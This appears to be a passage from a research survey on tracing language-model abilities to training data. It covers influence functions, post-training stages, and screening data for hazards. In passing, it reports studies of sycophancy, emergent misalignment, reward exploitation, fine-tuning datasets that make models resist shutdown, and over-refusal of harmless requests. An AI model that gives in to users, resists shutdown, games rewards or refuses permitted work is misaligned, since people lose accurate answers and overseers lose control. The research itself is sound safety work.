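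The idea goes back to the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule that I. J. Good published in 1953. If 2,000 of 10,000 observations are of things seen only once, the chance that the next observation will be something new is about 20%. Many single sightings suggest that the sample is missing a lot. Kalai and Vempala used this rule in 2024 to argue that a well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things are true, must generate falsehoods at about the monofact rate or more. Such a model gives some probability to statements absent from its training data, and in their theory nearly all of those are false.

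Uzunoglu and colleagues changed one assumption. In science, they argue, some unseen statements are more plausible than others. They suppose that each plausible candidate has a probability between α and β of being true. If μ is the monofact rate, and one ignores calibration and sampling errors, the expected probability D that the model gives to true statements it has never seen satisfies

α (1 − ρ) μ ≤ D ≤ β μ

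where ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that are not even plausible. With μ = 0.4, α = 0.2, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3, for example, D lies between 5.6% and 20%. Both limits rise in proportion to μ. So does the risk of error: if half of the plausible candidates are true, the model should produce one falsehood from among them for every discovery.

To test this, they fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on sets of equal size with monofact rates from 0 to 100%. The first task was to propose the formula of a material with given properties. The correct formulas had first appeared in a public database after the training data was collected. The second task was to find a single change to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity. The number of correct answers rose with the monofact rate in both tasks and both models. In a check on the materials task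 with gpt-oss-20b, false answers also rose.

Training sets with a high monofact rate are usually more varied, and that variety could be a simpler explanation for the rise in discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore built more training sets for the materials task, each with 10,000 examples covering exactly 5,000 combinations of chemical elements. The sets differed only in the share of combinations that occurred once, and discoveries still rose with that share. The relationship disappeared when they trained on the same examples three or five times in the second stage of fine-tuning. In those runs, calibration error grew with the monofact rate, which the theory predicts would weaken the effect.

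The word "fact" is used loosely here. In the materials task, a monofact is a combination of elements with only one example. In the DNA task, it is a sequence of 200 bases that overlaps with any other training example on at most 150 of them. "Discovery" means recovering a known answer that was missing from the training data, so a different formula that also met the requirements would count as wrong. All the experiments used fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the monofact rate of a pretraining corpus has the same effect. Scientific subject matter alone does not explain the result, but it does matter, since models fine-tuned only on DNA data did much worse on materials, whatever the monofact rate.

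If the result holds more widely, an ability can be traced partly to a statistic of the whole corpus, which no list of influential documents or regions would reveal. Whether a document contains a monofact depends on every other document, because adding a second example elsewhere changes the count even though the first document stays the same.

### What a region cannot tell

If an answer repeats a sentence from one document, a person can read that document and judge whether the model copied the sentence. Knowing only that the answer drew on "literature" doesn't establish whether the model copied, or who should receive credit or payment. It also can't explain a mistake in a single answer, which may come from one bad source among otherwise reliable texts of that kind.

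An average for a region also hides what its documents have in common. Matlin and colleagues found that the 20 regions with the highest scores for SocialIQA fall into two groups of ten, one full of conversation and the other closer to long manuals. They add that their unlearning experiment does not show how such text shapes the model. Perhaps the text helps because people in it state what they want, or perhaps just because it uses the second person. A topic label can't distinguish these possibilities, so a developer who collected more text with the same label might miss the feature that mattered.

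The map also depends on how pages are divided into regions, even when the scores stay the same. WebOrganizer sorts pages by topic and format, so a map built on it can show that customer support matters, but not that written-out intermediate steps do, because those appear in textbooks, forums and code. Removing a region also changes more than the mix of topics, because documents on the same topic tend to be similar in length, style and quality.

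Tracing an ability to regions of text takes fewer experiments than tracing it to single documents. Four types of text have 16 possible combinations, so a researcher could train a small model on each one and calculate exact Shapley values. The 24 topics in WebOrganizer have about 17 million combinations, and the number for all 576 regions has 174 digits. Calculating exact credit is therefore practical only when the regions are so broad that the answer is hardly informative.

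## Can tracing explain behaviour added after pretraining?

Most of the sources described so far are pretraining text, but a released assistant has also gone through post-training, usually in several stages (three for OLMo 3). In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts with good responses, computing the pretraining loss only on the response tokens. In preference training, they give it two responses to the same prompt and raise the probability of the better one relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

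Influence functions assume one loss and one fixed dataset, but each training stage has its own loss, and the last stage has no fixed dataset. A later stage can also bring out an ability that an earlier one taught. If a model starts solving equations after fine-tuning on 1,000 worked examples, it may have learned the algebra from them, or it may only have learned to use algebra it already knew. Ruis and colleagues faced this problem too, since they scored pretraining documents by their influence on answers that fine-tuned versions of their models had written.

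### Passing a score from one stage to the next

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, extended the influence function to a model that developers pretrain and then fine-tune. They treat fine-tuning as minimising

L_ft(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖²

where L_ft is the average fine-tuning loss and θ_pt stands for the pretrained parameters. The penalty, with strength α, ties the fine-tuned parameters θ_ft to θ_pt. If removing a pretraining document would have shifted θ_pt, part of that shift therefore carries over to θ_ft. The score for document z and query q is

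∇L(q, θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt)

The two factors on the right give the shift in the pretrained parameters, as in the ordinary formula. The factor with H_ft, the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, determines how much of the shift survives. In a direction where that loss has curvature σ, the surviving share is α/(σ + α). (The formula leaves out the α on top, which is the same for every document and doesn't affect the ranking.)

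Suppose a researcher fine-tunes the earlier one-parameter model, whose guess was 5, on the number 8, with α = 2. The guess settles at 6.5. Removing one 9 from the pretraining data would have lowered the guess by 0.0134 before fine-tuning, but only half as much after it. In a model with more parameters, pretraining data keeps the most influence in the parameter directions that the fine-tuning data does not affect.

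Real fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. Bao and colleagues add it afterwards, assuming that fine-tuned parameters stay close to pretrained ones. In the two pairs of models they checked, the weights had moved by at most 8% of their original size. This supports the assumption, but it doesn't show that the penalty describes how the weights moved. Even these small changes were enough to make the models follow instructions.

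The method was tested on BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, by asking factual questions and searching for sentences that state the answers. With very little damping, it found more of these sentences than BM25 or an ordinary influence function computed on the fine-tuned model alone. With more damping, the advantage nearly disappeared, and even the best results were far from perfect. The test also measures whether the method finds text that states a fact, which is often not the text that influences the model, and no model was retrained to check for influence.

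In one example, dolly-v2-3b, an open model with about three billion parameters, wrongly answered that fortune cookies come from China. The top-scoring Wikipedia article says they are not a tradition in China and describes a similar cookie from nineteenth-century Kyoto.

### Finding the stage before the document

A simpler approach is to test the saved model after each stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) did this for sycophantic agreement, measured as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the rate.

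About half of the preference data paired a response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, with a worse one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses counted as better, the trained model gave in 0.6% of the time.

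That is strong evidence of a cause, but no single document shows it. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples had a user correcting a fact, and the model never wrongly gave in to the correction. Removing up to 60,000 examples that an attribution method picked out made little difference. Preference training reinforces whatever separates the better teacher from the worse one, and a readiness to give in was apparently present to a small degree across all their responses, so the source, like the monofact rate, is a property of the whole dataset.

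*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning largely establish sycophancy, and that preference training often adds little. Three other tests of sycophancy reached a different conclusion, but the results are compatible. Blank and colleagues found that the original preference data of another open model, Tülu 3, slightly reduced sycophancy, while new responses from the two Qwen models more than doubled it. Which stage is responsible depends on the data used in it, and probably also on the test.

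Comparing training stages can't show whether a later stage created a behaviour or brought out one learned earlier. This matters for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that pretraining teaches the model to represent villains and fine-tuning makes those representations more active.

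*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four open models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. Artificially strengthening one such feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its responses misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

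They then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The form of the text evidently matters at this stage. The experiment doesn't rule out that the web documents contributed during pretraining, because adding text to a finished model doesn't show what would have happened if that text had been removed before pretraining.

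### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

An influence function needs a query, and one harmful answer is a poor stand-in for a harmful disposition. For an answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law, ordinary influence functions pointed to training text about legal terms and tax relief. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the answer with a direction inside the model that represents the trait. If v is that direction and a(x) the activations at one layer on a test input x, the score is

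∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

This estimates how extra weight on training example z would change the trait's activation, apart from the sign. For the revenge answer, it pointed to text about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

The main tests used two open models, with seven and eight billion parameters, and four fine-tuning datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and school mathematics with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. Kowal and colleagues ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained, and had another language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the retrained model was. Removing the top examples reduced the trait in every case, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. With insecure code, a model trained on the full dataset scored about 1 out of 100 for "evil", while one trained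 only on a highly ranked subset scored around 10.

Concept Influence is no faster than an ordinary influence function. The speed-up comes from two approximations that drop the Hessian and the parameter gradients:

| Method | What it measures for a training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on the loss of a test answer | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the trait's activation | 1,170 seconds |
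| Projection difference | How much more the training response activates the trait than the model's own response does | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | How much the training response activates the trait | 57 seconds |

The vector filter is 20.4 times as fast as an influence function, and projection difference is 8.2 times as fast. The real advantage is larger, because the times for the two slow methods don't include estimating the curvature.

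The approximations work well when the training examples resemble the trait, because they measure what a text expresses rather than what training on it would do. Bad medical advice looks harmful, so the activations it produces point towards "evil". Wrong sums don't look harmful, and on the mathematics data the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples.

On OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations, the vector filter did best. Fine-tuning on the full English set raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, but with an "evil" score of 0.8. The differences in "evil" score are small on a 100-point scale, but the result suggests that developers could screen ordinary post-training data before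 using it, provided they first specify the trait they want to screen for.

### Does editing influential examples work better than reweighting them?

An influence score predicts the effect of changing a training example's weight. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this with the effect of changing the example's text. They mainly tested abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four open models with one to seven billion parameters and used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by their influence on 300 suitable refusals.

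The researchers then took the 2.5% of examples at either end of the ranking and deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses. The rewritten responses either declined to answer or encouraged answering, while the prompts stayed the same. Each run started from the same model and used the same data order, and random examples served as a control.

Deleting and reweighting had weak effects that sometimes went the wrong way, and other weights did not help. Rewriting moved abstention strongly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The same contrast appeared when they repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. These are its scores on HarmBench, a safety test on which the model scored 0.841 without any changes:

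| Change | Highest-scoring examples | Lowest-scoring examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the supposedly helpful examples made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the weight of the supposedly harmful ones made it slightly safer. Rewriting examples so that the response complied reduced safety far more, especially when the highest-scoring examples were rewritten instead of random ones. On a set of jailbreak prompts, however, the two choices gave similar results, 0.334 and 0.346. Rewriting responses as refusals halved the score on XSTest, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the model refusing harmless requests.

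This makes influence scores useful to a developer choosing which examples to edit. It is less useful for tracing, because a rewritten example is new training data and its effect doesn't show what the original taught. Deleting the originals would have tested that, but the deletions mostly failed. Kowal and colleagues had more success with deletion, probably because half of their data was deliberately harmful. In ordinary fine-tuning data, many examples may support the same behaviour, so enough would remain to teach it after removing 2.5% of the data.

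### When the model writes its own training text

In reinforcement learning, a training example is a rollout, an answer that the model wrote and a program scored. Each rollout changes the parameters, and the changed model then writes different rollouts, so removing one would also alter the later training data. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) made the first attempt at attribution under these conditions and avoided the problem by looking at one round of training at a time. The rollouts are fixed within a round, so each record's gradient could be compared with the gradient of the behaviour, as in supervised training. In the paper's simple navigation tasks, the most harmful records were those where the program had wrongly estimated how good an action was.

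Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, followed the effect across rounds. Removing a record displaces the parameters by Δ, and each later step changes the displacement to

(I − ηH) Δ + B Δ₀

The first term is the one MAGIC uses for ordinary training. In the second, Δ₀ is the displacement at the start of the round, and B describes how a displaced model would have produced different data. On two simulated-robot tasks, the LDS was 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for gradient dot products. Leaving out B made almost no difference. But the test covered only two rounds, so the changed data had little time to have an effect, and Liu and colleagues say the second term could be larger in other settings.

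Most of the work on language models uses attribution to speed up training rather than to explain its result. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, found that generating rollouts took 320 seconds per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while the update took 36 seconds. To avoid generating new rollouts just to score prompts, they used answers collected before training. Choosing the top-scoring 10% of prompts at each stage cut the number of steps by a factor of 2.66. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, discard rollouts whose gradients point away from those of good worked solutions. *SimHack* (2026) presents a way to predict, before a training run, when a model will start exploiting flaws in its reward and which prompts are likely to trigger this.

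Better training doesn't prove that the scores identify causes. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether they do by planting a behaviour with a known cause. He taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first through ten fine-tuning examples and then through a bonus reward early in reinforcement learning. In a similar earlier experiment, removing the rewarded rollouts made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing random ones had no effect.

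The attribution methods picked out the responsible rollouts at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking training steps by gradient size alone, without reference to the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three runs. The training method compares several answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing when all of them get the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, which led to larger updates. Among the early steps where the model was learning, no method did noticeably better than random selection.

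That failure was partly due to the method, which gave all the rollouts in a step the same gradient. When Nautiyal computed separate gradients, the results changed between runs and even between two sets of answers from the same model. However, the gradient on the tokens of "QZXBT" consistently pointed towards the behaviour in all three runs, which suggests that scoring tokens may work better than scoring whole rollouts.

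### Abilities that need both stages

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already produces at least occasionally. Suppose pretraining on some class of documents raises the chance of solving a hard problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 0.16% to 15%, so the model has something to learn from. After many rounds of training, it may solve the problem every time. The documents alone would have left its success rate at 1%, but without them it would rarely have earned a reward.

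There is then no single answer to how much of the final ability came from each stage, just as there was none for the two documents that a model needed together. The methods above don't help, because the multi-stage formula assumes a fixed fine-tuning dataset and the reinforcement-learning methods start from a finished pretrained model. A direct test would pretrain one model with the documents and another without them, then put both through the same reinforcement learning. This would measure the joint effect of a whole class of text, but it would require two complete training runs.

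Few people outside the companies that develop language models could attempt to trace behaviour added after pretraining. Vetter and colleagues had to search a substitute corpus because the developers of their four models have not disclosed the actual training corpora. Blank and colleagues worked with OLMo and Tülu because few other developers release both their post-training data and the checkpoints between stages. Tracing behaviour to individual rollouts also requires saved copies of the rollouts, their rewards and many intermediate checkpoints. Nautiyal had saved only hashes of the text, which are short codes that cannot be turned back into words, so he had to generate new answers for part of his study.

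Keeping the text would take little storage. A thousand steps, each with 128 answers of 8,192 tokens, would come to about four gigabytes at four bytes per token. Checkpoints would take far more. A copy of even a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes three gigabytes, so saving one at every step would take three terabytes.

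## Can attribution run from documents to the abilities they feed?

In the studies so far, researchers start from something a model does and search for the training text that contributed to it. A developer deciding whether to train on a new collection of text starts from the text instead and asks which abilities it would contribute to.

Influence scores can be arranged in a table with one row for every document and one column for every query. Ordinary attribution sorts a column to find the documents that matter most for one query. Sorting a row of the same table instead finds the queries that one document affects most.

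### The same formula fills rows and columns

The matrix in the middle of the influence formula is symmetric, so swapping the two gradients leaves the score unchanged:

(1/N) ∇L(q)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z) = (1/N) ∇L(z)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(q)

A program fills a query's column by multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse matrix, but it can fill a document's row by multiplying the document's gradient instead and going through the queries. Query batching already works row by row, since it handles one document at a time. Ruis and colleagues computed five million rows for each of their models, although they ranked the documents within each column.

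Scores in a row need a common scale because they come from different queries, and the log-probability of a long completion can change more than that of a one-word answer. Scale doesn't affect the ranking within a column, where all the scores come from the same query. One way to make the columns comparable is to divide each score by the information in the completion, as Ruis and colleagues did.

Some methods are much harder to reverse in practice. Each MAGIC pass handles only one query, so a row of 1,000 queries takes 1,000 passes. Yet MAGIC was the most accurate of the four methods compared in *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library. The comparison used a fine-tuned GPT-2, 50 queries and 400 retrained models. MAGIC's average LDS was 0.98, compared with 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar, the method best suited to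 a very wide table.

### Four documents and a missing column

Here is an invented table with four documents. A developer has tested the first three abilities, and nobody has thought of the fourth:

| Document | Translate from Turkish | Add two numbers | Name Belgium's capital | Decode Morse code (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish phrasebook | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Page of worked sums | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
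| Guide to Brussels | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Radio operator's manual | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

With only the first three columns, the highest score in the manual's row is 0.02, for addition. The developer would conclude that the manual helps slightly with arithmetic and does little else. Its largest effect is on decoding Morse code, but the table has a column for that only if someone writes a Morse query. Adding the column changes none of the other scores, so the developer could not have inferred the effect from the first three. Reading along a row was meant to produce a list of abilities, but it requires that list to begin with.

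The developer could read the manual and guess that Morse code belongs on the list, but such guesses work only when a document's effects resemble its contents. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to build 6,575 fine-tuning datasets that each give a model a behaviour unrelated to the dataset's subject. Each has about 150 questions and answers, and many look like ordinary training data. One consists of everyday questions, yet a model fine-tuned on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

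Ye and colleagues then asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose the resulting behaviour from a list of eight. In 63% of trials, they chose a behaviour that the dataset had induced, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%. However, about two thirds of the datasets in the test made the model resist being shut down, so always giving that answer would have scored about 67%.

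Random guessing scores so well because most of the datasets induce several behaviours. Ye and colleagues had built each dataset to produce a single behaviour, and they discovered the others only after the human study. Although they had a list of eight behaviours, they had at first checked each dataset only for the one it was meant to produce.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026), which also tries to predict unintended behaviour before training, reports that neither people nor frontier models can identify the signals effectively. GPT-5.6 Sol's high score doesn't necessarily contradict this, because choosing from eight options is much easier than thinking of the behaviour unprompted.

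### How many prompts would cover the abilities?

Instead of writing a list, a developer could sample a large number of prompts and hope that the important abilities turn up. Suppose an ability shows in a fraction p of the prompts. The chance that n independent prompts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, this has to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≈ ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p

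An ability that shows in one prompt in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 prompts. The table compares this with the numbers of queries in two of the largest studies, treating them as random samples:

| Number of queries | Rarest ability with a 95% chance of turning up | Chance of meeting a one-in-100,000 ability |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (Ruis and colleagues, per model) | 1 prompt in 27 | 0.08% |
| 5,415 (Chang and colleagues, facts) | 1 prompt in 1,800 | 5.3% |
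| 300,000 | 1 prompt in 100,000 | 95% |

These figures make both studies look better than they should, because neither drew its queries at random from everything a model might do. Chang and colleagues used facts written into 97 templates, and such prompts can't reveal that a model can write a sonnet, however many are used. Ruis and colleagues chose kinds of reasoning that their models could already do, which was sensible for tracing known abilities but can't uncover unknown ones.

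Finding one rare ability is also easier than finding all of them. If a model had 1,000 abilities that each appeared in one prompt in 100,000, it would take about 990,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing them all.

The main difficulties are deciding which prompts to sample from and recognising an unfamiliar ability among 300,000 answers. Computation is a smaller problem. Ruis and colleagues couldn't go far beyond 80 queries because they had to hold all the query gradients in memory, but TrackStar's short vectors remove that limit. At two bytes per number, 300,000 of these vectors would take up 39 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the space needed for the vectors of Chang and colleagues' corpus.

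### Documents that work only together

Even with a complete list of abilities, the rows would miss some effects, because each row describes one document and some abilities depend on a combination of documents. In the earlier example, a model needed two documents to say which sea the water of the village of Orlen reaches. If either document is added to a corpus that lacks the other, the model still can't answer, so each document's effect is zero. The effects also sum to zero, although adding both documents teaches the model the answer.

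Once a model has trained on both documents, the sum of their effects is too high instead of too low. Each document has an effect of 1, so the sum is 2, but removing both loses only one answer. The entries in a row therefore depend on what else is in the corpus.

Quirke and colleagues state the assumption behind the usual scores openly: the effect of removing a set of documents is roughly the sum of their separate effects. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that this is a consequence of estimating along a straight line, and that real retraining has no such property. They add a term for the curvature of the query's loss. The estimated effect of removing a set S becomes

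(1/N) ∇f ᵀ u + (1/2N²) uᵀ H_f u

Here f is the loss on the query and H_f is its Hessian. The vector u is the sum of H⁻¹∇L(z) over the documents in S. The first term is the ordinary sum of influence scores. The second term contains a contribution from every pair of documents. A pair's contribution is positive when the two documents would move the parameters in directions that affect the query similarly.

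In the one-parameter model from earlier, removing all hundred 9s raises the loss on the query 8 by 16. The ordinary scores add up to 8 and the new term adds 1.78, for an estimated rise of 9.78. Most of the error remains because the formula still estimates how far the parameter moves by adding up the effects of removing each document on its own.

On small classifiers, including the image network ResNet-9, the extra term made the estimates follow the results of retraining substantially better. Heo and colleagues also used the term to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, where it penalised examples similar to those already chosen. This method beat the others on five of seven tasks, while choosing by ordinary influence did worse than choosing at random. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) had earlier tried a similar approach that worked for linear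 models, but its estimates for neural networks did not correlate significantly with the results of retraining.

Finding unknown combinations is much harder than scoring a chosen group. Chang and colleagues' 365 million passages form about 67 quadrillion pairs, and a formula for pairs has no separate term for abilities that need three documents. Researchers can also look for combinations by retraining a model on many subsets of the data. *ProxySPEX* (2025) does this for a small image classifier and finds near-duplicate images whose effects overlap and images of different classes that help in combination. But each subset requires training a new model, which is infeasible for pretraining.

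### Facts that no document states

A model can also learn something that appears only as a pattern across thousands of documents. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between real cities and places with invented names, such as "City 50337". No example gave City 50337's location. One distance places it somewhere on a circle on the globe, and a second usually narrows that to two points, so locating it requires several examples. They also added noise to the distances and left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres.

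Treutlein and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models which city the invented name stood for, and the models gave the right one, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average. When asked to choose the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, the models gave the right dish an average probability of 57%. They answered without writing out any reasoning. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was given up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the locations during training.

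In another task, each training example was a single coin toss. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues used the probabilities a model stated to identify which coin it had trained on, and succeeded in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4.

This is a serious problem for anyone who starts from the documents. Each of the five hidden places had 5,045 training examples, so if the examples contributed equally to revealing the place's identity, each would get about 0.02% of the credit. A developer who checked them one by one would probably approve them all, and would see even those tiny scores only after thinking to ask which city "City 50337" was. Treutlein and colleagues raise the same concern about dangerous knowledge, because a model may be able to infer a fact from remaining hints even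 after every document that states it has been deleted.

Other experiments have found similar inferences. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to choose risky options could then report being risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models also learn more from a source when other training text supports it than when other text contradicts it. One document can therefore change the influence of another without mentioning the other's subject.

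Treutlein and colleagues used specially built datasets, and the models' success rate varied with the task and the wording of the question, so these results do not mean that models combine everything they have learned. Models often fail to link two separate facts without written reasoning. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that they can learn to do so, but only with a lot of training data.

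*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested models on two-step questions, which require combining two facts that share a name. When the shared name had not appeared in any two-step training question, a standard transformer (the usual design for language models) answered almost none of them. A modified design that passed the shared name on to a second round of processing could answer them almost perfectly, but only when it was trained on the answers alone. When it was trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it still recalled both facts.

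### Abilities that the prompts do not bring out

A model may have an ability that it doesn't show on the prompts used to test it. The arithmetic models described earlier failed almost every problem worded in ordinary English, so a developer who tested only that wording would have left arithmetic off the list of abilities.

Influence scores have an advantage here because a researcher can compute them on a correct answer they write themselves, even if the model never gives it. But the researcher has to know what the answer should be, which is easy for a sum and hard for an unforeseen behaviour.

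The alternative is to collect the model's own answers and score them, which works only if the behaviour appears in them. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) traced emergent misalignment this way in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They took ten answers to each of 44 prompts, had another model rate them, and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its rating was from the average for that prompt. If all ten answers get the same rating, every weight is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. A behaviour that appears once in 100,000 answers would almost certainly be absent from all 440, so the method would have nothing to trace.

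More testing of the same kind may not help. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshop papers on trustworthy language technology, reports a proof that a model can pass every safety test based only on its answers and still become severely misaligned after one harmless-looking training step. Gradients contain more information than answers do, but researchers usually choose their queries by looking at answers.

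### Screening text against a fixed list of dangers

Tracing a document to the abilities it feeds is more useful when a developer already knows which abilities to worry about. The developer can then check whether a suspect document or part of the corpus contributes to any ability on a short list. Rathi and Radford explain why this would improve on ordinary filtering. An ideal filter would remove the tokens that directly improve a dangerous ability, but their classifier removes tokens related to it by topic. The classifier could, for example, remove harmless text about medicine and keep text on another subject that teaches the dangerous ability.

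Quirke and colleagues tried such a screen on knowledge related to biological weapons. They took a model that O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained on filtered text, then fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from a collection made for unlearning hazardous knowledge. They used MAGIC to score every token by its influence on multiple-choice biosecurity questions. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on the questions by 0.062, while removing random tokens raised it by 0.003.

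That is a clear success for the scores, but the test was easier than screening a web corpus, where relevant text would be much rarer. Quirke and colleagues also report the change in loss, which doesn't show how many more questions the model got wrong.

Paulo and colleagues asked whether influence scores add anything to a classifier that simply recognises harmful text. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to the 44 prompts misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained with 12 random seeds, choosing the examples either by influence or with WildGuard, a safety classifier:

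| Examples removed | Misaligned answers, chosen by influence | Misaligned answers, chosen by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| The highest-scoring 20% | about 40% | no significant change |
| The lowest-scoring 20% | almost 55% | about 47% |

Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. All the examples were harmful, so WildGuard could only rank them by how harmful they looked, whereas the influence scores partly captured how much each example affected the model. When half of the training data was good advice, WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, and using it changed the misalignment rate about as much as using the influence scores did. So a classifier may be enough when the dangerous text is easy to recognise.

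Examples with low influence scores could still be unsafe. Some selections of just 5% of the bad advice produced misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and others up to 60%. The scores also carried over only partly from the model that produced them to other models, so a developer can't assume that a document judged safe for one model is safe for another.

Paulo and colleagues also could not run the screen until the model was misaligned, because they needed answers from the misaligned model. Kowal and colleagues tested a vector filter that can run earlier, because it needs only the model as it was before fine-tuning.

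Errors in attribution scores matter more when a developer acts on them. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that unreliable scores could lead people to blame the wrong source or delete harmless text. A developer could also miss harmful text, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that it is hard to be sure all harmful material has been removed from such large datasets. It adds that researchers are still uncertain how particular features of the data lead to new abilities.

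For a whole dataset, a developer can instead fill the row by experiment, training one model with the dataset and one without it, then running every test on both. This takes only two training runs however many tests there are, whereas measuring an exact column takes a run for every document. The dataset's effect must be large enough to stand out from the randomness of training. Ye and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, fine-tuning a model with 1.7 billion parameters on each dataset and comparing it with the original. Even then, running all eight tests on thousands of models would have been impractical, so they estimated from a sample how often the datasets had unintended effects.

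## Can attribution find abilities that nobody has named?

An influence score needs a query, so ordinary attribution can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to ask about. Researchers have tried to work without a list of abilities by grouping texts by how the model responds to them, by starting from parts of the network, and by comparing one training set with another.

### Grouping predictions by their gradients

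Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a model's knowledge and skills come in separate units, which they called quanta, and that the model has either learned each one or not. They looked for quanta in the smallest of the open Pythia models, which has 19 million parameters excluding token embeddings. They reasoned that if the model uses the same internal mechanism to predict two tokens, the gradients of the loss on those tokens should point in similar directions.

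They started with 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly with a loss below 0.1, which means a probability above 90%. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each token and scale it to length one.
2. Take the dot product of every pair of gradients. This is the cosine of the angle between them, cᵢⱼ.
3. Convert it to a similarity, sᵢⱼ = 1 − arccos(cᵢⱼ) / π, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.
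4. Apply spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links in a network and divides the network into a chosen number of groups, keeping the strong links inside the groups. For the examples they published, the number was 400.

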